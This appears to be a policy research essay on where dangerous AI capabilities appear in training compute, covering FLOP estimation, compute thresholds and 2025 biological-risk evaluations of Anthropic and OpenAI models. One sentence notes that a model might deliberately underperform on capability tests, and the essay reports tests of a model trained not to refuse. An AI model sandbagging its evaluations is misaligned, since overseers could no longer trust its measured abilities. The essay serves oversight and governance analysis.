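# Estimating the training compute at which AI models gain dangerous capabilities, from published evaluations

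## What does it mean to locate a dangerous capability in training compute?

Some proposals for international agreements on AI include a compute cap, a rule that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. The reasoning is that developers have made models more capable largely by using more computation to train them, and that some capabilities could cause severe harm. A model might help someone without specialist training obtain a biological weapon. It might also break into computer networks, or work for long periods without human direction, including on AI research. The cap should be lower than the amount of computation at which the worrying capability appears. Since 2023, AI companies and government institutes have published results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help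 a person do it. Outside researchers have estimated how much computation was used to train many of the same models. Comparing the two sets of figures produces a wide scatter, and interpreting it requires a few concepts.

### What a cap counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used in a model's final training. People often confuse this total with hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has covered and a chip's speed to the speed of the car. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about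 20,000 of these chips six months, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training compute properly covers both stages, but many published figures cover only pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually used about 1 percent as much compute. The EU's AI Act counts both stages, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found the question still in dispute. The 1 percent figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that the compute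 developers used on reinforcement learning for reasoning was growing tenfold every three to five months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and could soon make up most of the total.

Although the worry is about what models can do, the reason to write a cap in FLOP is mostly that a developer can calculate a run's training compute beforehand, from the planned architecture and the amount of data. Developers have to do this anyway to book the chips. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Researchers have tried to forecast them, but Heim and Koessler call such forecasts highly unreliable, pointing to how much the forecasters disagreed. A rule against building a model with some ability would therefore take effect only after someone had built it, perhaps without knowing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of an international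 pause mechanism, adds that evaluators cannot test for failures that nobody has thought of.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Regulators and companies already use several kinds of thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes by what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Providers of models above that threshold have to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. A risk threshold is a limit on the combined likelihood and severity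 of harm. Industries with long accident records can use risk thresholds. For example, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

AI has no such record, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of its risk too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They would have companies first settle how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds where the risk would pass the limit. Companies would base decisions on these capability thresholds and use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Companies have mostly taken the same approach. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds were the most common type in developers'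 safety frameworks.

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set one capability threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed protections against misuse and against theft of its weights, which Anthropic together called ASL-3. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards to be sufficient, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter.

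It is easy to read too much into a company's published determination of where a model stands. A finding that a model is "far enough below" a capability threshold builds in a margin. A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed the threshold may add the safeguards anyway, so the first model to get them may not have been trained with the amount of compute at which the capability appeared. Determinations made under different versions of a company's policy also may not be comparable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, and the company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The main parts of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since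 8 July, are a safety roadmap and a set of risk reports with outside review.

A compute cap bans training runs that exceed a compute threshold. If the cap is meant to prevent a particular capability, whoever sets it has to estimate how much training compute, in FLOP, models need to reach the threshold for that capability.

### The relation between compute and capability

Training compute is only one of the things that make a model capable, so finding the first model that reached a threshold and using its training compute is not enough to locate the capability.

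Algorithms improve, so a developer can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both this saving and the gain in capability at fixed compute, but the saving is the relevant measure for a cap on training compute. Post-training can also add a great deal of ability with little compute. And a model's measured ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance with prompts, tools, extra running time or fine-tuning. Running time alone may matter a lot. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ when it reasons at length and samples many answers. The Machine Intelligence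 Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten without losing capability requires about 25 times as much compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to run the model.

Researchers compare such gains by asking how many times larger the training run would have to be to give the same improvement. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Multiply a model's training compute by all its gains since some reference date and the product is its effective compute. In base-10 logarithms the product becomes a sum, and a capability appears when

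log C + a + p + e ≥ θ

Here C is training compute in FLOP, a is algorithmic progress since the reference date, p is the effect of post-training, and e is the effect of elicitation. One unit of a, p or e is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Since C already includes the FLOP used in post-training, p covers only the gains from post-training beyond what those FLOP contribute. The threshold θ is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute needed to reach the capability at the reference date, using that date's post-training and testing methods.

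Two invented models, Alder and Birch, illustrate the consequences. Suppose the reference date is January 2023 and some capability has a θ of 27.0, meaning a developer would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to get it then. Alder is a large model from a year later. Birch comes a year after Alder. Its developer has a tenth of the compute but better algorithms and post-training, and its testers try harder.

| | Alder | Birch |
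|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| log C | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Algorithmic progress, a | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Post-training, p | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Elicitation, e | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 27.0 | 27.0 |

Alder and Birch both just reach the capability level, so a study of Alder would correctly report that the capability appears at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and a study of Birch would correctly report 10²⁵. A cap between those amounts would have stopped Alder and allowed Birch, though both have the capability.

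If Birch's testers had stopped at the level of effort that Alder's testers made, the sum would have been 26.8, and they would have reported that Birch lacked the capability. If the reference date were instead January 2024, with Alder's methods as the standard of that date, Alder's three gains would all drop to zero, Birch's would shrink to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the same capability would have a θ of 26.0. A value of θ is therefore meaningful only when the date and method are given with it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a proposal to handle the date as economists handle inflation, by writing a threshold as, for example, 10²⁵ FLOP of 2023-level effective compute.

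Evaluations can only bound θ. If a model passes, θ is no higher than that model's sum, and if it fails under strong elicitation, θ is higher. A failure under weak elicitation is only weak evidence of this. To estimate θ precisely, one would want a pass and a failure under strong elicitation from models with similar sums, with a, p and e known for both.

The relation is a simplification in several ways. Adding the terms assumes that the gains are independent, yet Heim and Koessler cite evidence that some post-training techniques work better on larger models, which would make p grow with C. Elicitation also has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from many ways of using extra inference compute level off, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to use most of it. Algorithmic progress also requires compute for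 experiments, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that restricting compute would slow a down as well.

There is also the word "appears". Smaller early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic, and the scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues recount the case along with the objection to it, that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Their reply is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that count, since an arithmetic answer is right or it isn't. I suspect

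 the reply carries over to most dangerous capabilities, but it makes θ depend on the pass mark as well, and a stricter test gives a higher level.

The term a, for algorithmic progress, may be the least settled. Estimating it requires a measure of performance, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on one. Progress in predicting text is smooth and easy to measure, but it need not match progress in the skills that a biological or cyber evaluation tests. Partly for this reason, they advised regulators against using effective compute, though they hoped it might one day become a sort of "GDP per capita" for AI.

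### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (the error in its predictions), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that compute works better than the alternatives for a regulator who wants to find potentially dangerous models early, because it is easy to measure, available before training, and possible for outsiders to check. Cloud companies already track chip-hours to bill their customers, so they could confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer also can't get under a threshold by reducing compute without ending up with a weaker model, if its algorithms stay the same. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler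 estimate, on a rather optimistic assumption, that at 2024 rental prices the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, and those for 10²⁵ FLOP about $7 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

Capability evaluations measure danger more directly than training compute does, but they lack its practical advantages. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results, companies can choose which tests to run, and a model might deliberately underperform. It is also harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to prove that it has one.

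Part of the case depended on conditions in 2024. Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Longer running time and reinforcement learning have challenged both expectations. MIRI's analysis still gives them some support, since models with more training compute scored higher at every running budget it examined. Alder and Birch are consistent with that finding. More compute generally means more ability among models of the same date that are trained and tested in the same way, but a compute figure from one year can mislead when applied to the next.

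Heim and Koessler also defended something milder than a cap. They argued that regulators should attach lighter obligations to cruder proxies, so they wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and most later requirements to depend on capability thresholds. A cap is a ban, which is about the heaviest obligation a regulator can impose. They thought stricter requirements called for higher thresholds, and they saw reasons to raise a threshold over time, for example if large models turned out to be harmless or society learned to cope with them. A cap meant to prevent one named capability has less room to rise. Unless defences against the capability improve, the cap has to fall as a, p and e increase.

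## How well is the training compute of the evaluated models known?

The relation between compute and capability uses log C, but few developers publish C for the models they test for dangerous capabilities. Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the compute of many whose developers disclose nothing. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database held 70 notable new models from 2023 but compute figures for only 44 of them. Other researchers tend to start from the same data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast of how many models will pass 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, uses Epoch's dataset as its main source, so two publications that agree on a model's compute may well be repeating the same estimate.

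Estimators have three main ways to arrive at a number, and the choice depends on what the developer has let slip.

### Counting the operations

When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of data, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

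Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the figure, labeled "high-precision", on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network on each token. For these models, *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, calculates compute from the number of active parameters, which can be far below the advertised total. Epoch AI prefers this method wherever the necessary details are available, but for the leading closed models they usually aren't.

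### Counting the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs.

OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware used to train GPT-4, and Epoch AI relies on secondhand reporting for the rough size and length of the run. According to leaked figures, the run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 312 trillion operations per second per chip, that comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for 100 days at 50 percent. Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. The range is narrow, but it depends on the leaked figures being right.

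Estimates based on chip time also depend on the number format, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. OpenAI stated that training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time. At 35 percent utilisation, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips used 16-bit numbers and about twice as much if they used 8-bit numbers. Epoch counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

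Chip-hours are harder to convert to FLOP for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800 chips that Chinese firms use. For reinforcement learning they assumed 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Ten million H100-hours would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 percent and 1.8 × 10²⁴ at 5 percent. As post-training takes a larger share of the total, FLOP estimates based on chip-hours will become less precise.

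Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is its training cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per H100-hour, a typical rental price, $30 million would buy 15 million hours, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 percent utilisation. Epoch gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model.

### Inferring compute from test scores

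When Epoch has no usable information about a closed model's training data, chips or spending, it estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of several general benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

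Epoch AI tested the method by removing models of known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

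These tests used models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate their training compute, and the method's error on closed models could be larger. The method also assumes that a model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. Epoch tried to allow for this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It expects the method to overstate the compute of later models, since algorithms keep improving. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use extra compute when they answer. The mid-2025 list puts both above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no figure for either.

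### The figures for the evaluated models

The table gives Epoch's estimates, nearly all from the mid-2025 list, for nine models that developers have evaluated. The ranges for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are also Epoch's, and the range for GPT-4 comes from the chip calculation above. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, the range is the estimate divided and multiplied by 5, the upper end of the error interval.

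| Model and release | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Range (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | 1.8–3.4 × 10²⁵ | Leaked chip count and duration |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | 3 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Comments on cost |
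| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | None published | Chips, duration and xAI's statements |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | None published | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier models |
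| GPT-5, August 2025 | No figure | None | Very likely below GPT-4.5 | Reasoning about OpenAI's strategy |

The labels are rougher than they look. Epoch AI's database uses a slightly different set, with 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is labeled "low-precision" on the mid-2025 list, but the guide to the database uses it as an example of a speculative entry. A factor of 31 would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody seems to believe that range, and the label may not imply it, because Epoch grades each model by the least certain of its compute, parameters and dataset size, and OpenAI has published none of these for GPT-4.

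Several estimates also depend on one another. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was based partly on benchmark scores. It suggested that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up successor and that Opus 4, as a larger model, had almost certainly used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added that Opus 4 might be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In Epoch's table, the estimates for those two models differ by a factor of seven, and the one for Grok 3 is above the top of the range for Opus 4. Opus 4 is the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards, so it is likely to be a reference point for any compute cap aimed at biological weapons, but there is little outside evidence of how much compute it used.

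Epoch's estimate for Inflection-2.5 is a smaller example of how judgement affects the numbers. Inflection said the model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch's GPT-4 estimate. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much, and a better model had presumably used at least as much compute. The assumption was reasonable at the time, but GPT-5 was later an exception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model. The article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5 and calls the exact numbers uncertain.

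### Two answers for GPT-4.5

The benchmark method gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute, about three times GPT-4's. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as roughly ten times GPT-4, which would mean about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the company was talking about raw training compute, but it may have been including better algorithms. A tenfold increase in raw compute would fit OpenAI's past pattern, since the company had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, and 4.5 is half a generation.

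For an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI also judged that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, drawing on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate. Epoch based the spending estimate on chips rather than FLOP because it had more evidence about the cluster and the duration, and it did not convert the result to FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Both quantities being low or both being high is less likely than either alone, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle, around 2 × 10²⁶.

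Chip evidence seems a better guide to training compute than benchmark scores. Benchmark-based estimates assume that a model performs as well as models with that much compute usually do, and GPT-4.5 apparently didn't. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said in the Transformer news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A benchmark-based estimate would be too low for a large model that performed poorly for its size.

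The two estimates differ by a factor of three or four, which is within the method's stated error, but they fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI named Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed that level, and put GPT-4.5, released the same month, below it. Based on the chip evidence, GPT-4.5 also exceeded it. A study of which capabilities appeared below 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore include or exclude GPT-4.5's results depending on which of Epoch's pages the researcher used.

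### The circularity problem

Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are imprecise, and using them to study how capability depends on compute is also partly circular. Each estimate is a function of the model's scores, so plotting scores against it partly reproduces the curve that Epoch AI fitted to make the estimate. Epoch AI says that such estimates should be excluded from any analysis of the relationship between benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

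The invented models Alder and Birch, trained with 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP, show how estimates of training compute can mislead. Both have the same total of 27.0 once algorithms, post-training and elicitation are added. Suppose their developers keep the compute secret, their scores on general benchmarks follow the same totals, and an estimator has fitted curves to models built and tested with Alder's methods. The estimator would assign 10²⁶ FLOP to both models, which is right for Alder but ten times too high for Birch. A researcher who then compared their dangerous capabilities would conclude that the ability arrived at 10²⁶ FLOP both times. That agreement would be an artifact of the estimation method, which hides the effect of Birch's better algorithms.

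An inferred figure is therefore more like effective compute, measured relative to Llama 3-generation methods, than like C. Adding a separate adjustment for algorithmic progress counts part of that progress twice.

Circularity is somewhat less of a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations than for general benchmarks, since Epoch did not fit its curves to tests of virology or network intrusion. But some circularity remains, because a model that does well on graduate science questions will tend to do well on a test of biological knowledge. Dropping the benchmark-based entries would remove Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from the table. A strict researcher would also drop Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because they descend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would leave GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, whose compute estimates rest on a leak, a remark about cost and xAI's statements, respectively.

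### Closed models of 2026

Very few training compute figures are available for the closed models released in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6). If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have been about 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This extrapolation is a poor guide to any particular model's compute, because most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the largest runs grew much faster.

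The size of the largest data centre puts an approximate upper limit on training compute. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's trends page listed the largest known data centre as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Running at 35 percent utilisation for nine months, that data centre would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 24 times Grok 4's total. Models already on sale probably used far less, since training would have had to start at least nine months before release and use the whole site. A developer could in principle exceed the limit by training across several sites.

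Estimates of each developer's computing capacity should give tighter limits on training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A developer's capacity over the months before a release sets an upper limit on the compute of the final training run, and the share that usually goes to final runs gives a rough estimate below that limit. Denain and Wu put that share at 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its rival MiniMax. These figures cover three companies and measure spending. The share of FLOP would be somewhat higher, because research computing tends to use chips less efficiently.

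Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and if the developer also discloses the number of training tokens, they can calculate its training compute. If the model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation, the capability requires at most that much compute with the methods available at the time. This bound can't be used to estimate the compute of a closed model with the same capability, which may have used far more.

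Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that the figures are right or that companies have disclosed all the relevant runs.

### What belongs in the total

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide which compute to count. Epoch AI includes the pre-training of any base model in its headline figure, but records the compute of later fine-tuning in a separate column. Leaving out fine-tuning can matter. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the final runs had used 1 to 30 percent as much compute as the base model.

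Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which makes training compute harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Denain and Wu treat the generation of synthetic data as research spending, outside the final run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this issue when he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in its training.

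In a hypothetical case, a small model with 200 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger model with a trillion active parameters generated half of those tokens. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger model had itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The small model's training compute is then 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the narrowest count, 2.2 × 10²⁵ with the generation included, and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ with the larger model's training as well. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow the small model under the first two counts but not the third. However, if a developer used the larger model to generate data for ten small ones, the third count would include the larger model's training compute ten times.

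## Which models triggered biological-risk safeguards in 2025, and how much compute trained them?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released four models with extra safeguards against biological misuse: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5's reasoning model. No developer said that its model had reached the relevant capability threshold, and all described the safeguards as a precaution. Only Opus 4 has a published range for its training compute, in FLOP.

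### Claude Opus 4 and the two Sonnets

On the same day in May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard, ASL-2. The threshold that separated them, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), is the one in Anthropic's policy for helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models has the wording "create/obtain and deploy", while its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from the same month, also has "obtaining, producing, or deploying", under which help with any one of these might be enough. Anthropic measures the help against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as newer models spread.

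Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations, where a low score is evidence that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in evaluations, which would show that a model is above it, are harder to run and usually need human trials.

One trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical error.

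Anthropic considered risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and significantly higher at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule out the capability threshold. With a control score of 25 percent, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent, which is within the 13-point margin that Anthropic gives for Opus 4's score of 63 percent. No model could have shown an uplift of 5 in this trial, because that would have required a score of 125 percent.

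| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
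| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

In the virology tasks, a model with access to tools had to design sequences and write laboratory protocols for the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on the first task. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both, where Anthropic's scheme calls for further evaluation. On these tasks alone, Anthropic could not have ruled out the threshold for either model. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 based on other evidence, including Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 group in the uplift trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable, so its result of 1.70 may be too low.

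The models differed little on other tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average of 22.1 percent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than 3.7. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons-knowledge questions, although Anthropic considers the human grading on that test unreliable.

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and wanted practice in running them. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. The date of the first ASL-3 model therefore depended on Anthropic's release schedule as well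 as on what the model could do.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 give the clearest comparison of 2025, because one developer tested both at the same time against the same threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet 4 was trained with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would place the compute at which safeguards were triggered within that threefold range. However, both estimates are speculative, and Epoch's range for Opus 4 starts at its estimate for Sonnet 4. Its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes up to 1.0 × 10²⁶, twice the bottom of the Opus 4 range.

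### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It belongs to the same family as o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April, and can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. High means that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

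Several of the tests had expert baselines:

| Test | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | 40% (average) | All models above the baseline, including GPT-4o; ChatGPT agent no better than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | 42% (median of 19 PhD scientists), 54% (consensus) | ChatGPT agent the highest, but below both |
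| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (consensus) | All models above the first and below the second |

The second row shows how much the testing procedure can matter. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43 percent for o3 with web browsing, one percentage point above the median scientist's score. After OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online, o3's score fell below the median.

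OpenAI also had SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse requests. SecureBio found the model roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that benefited from searching and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions, ChatGPT agent got 4 right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. These questions favoured ChatGPT agent, since SecureBio picked ones that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model, rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months.

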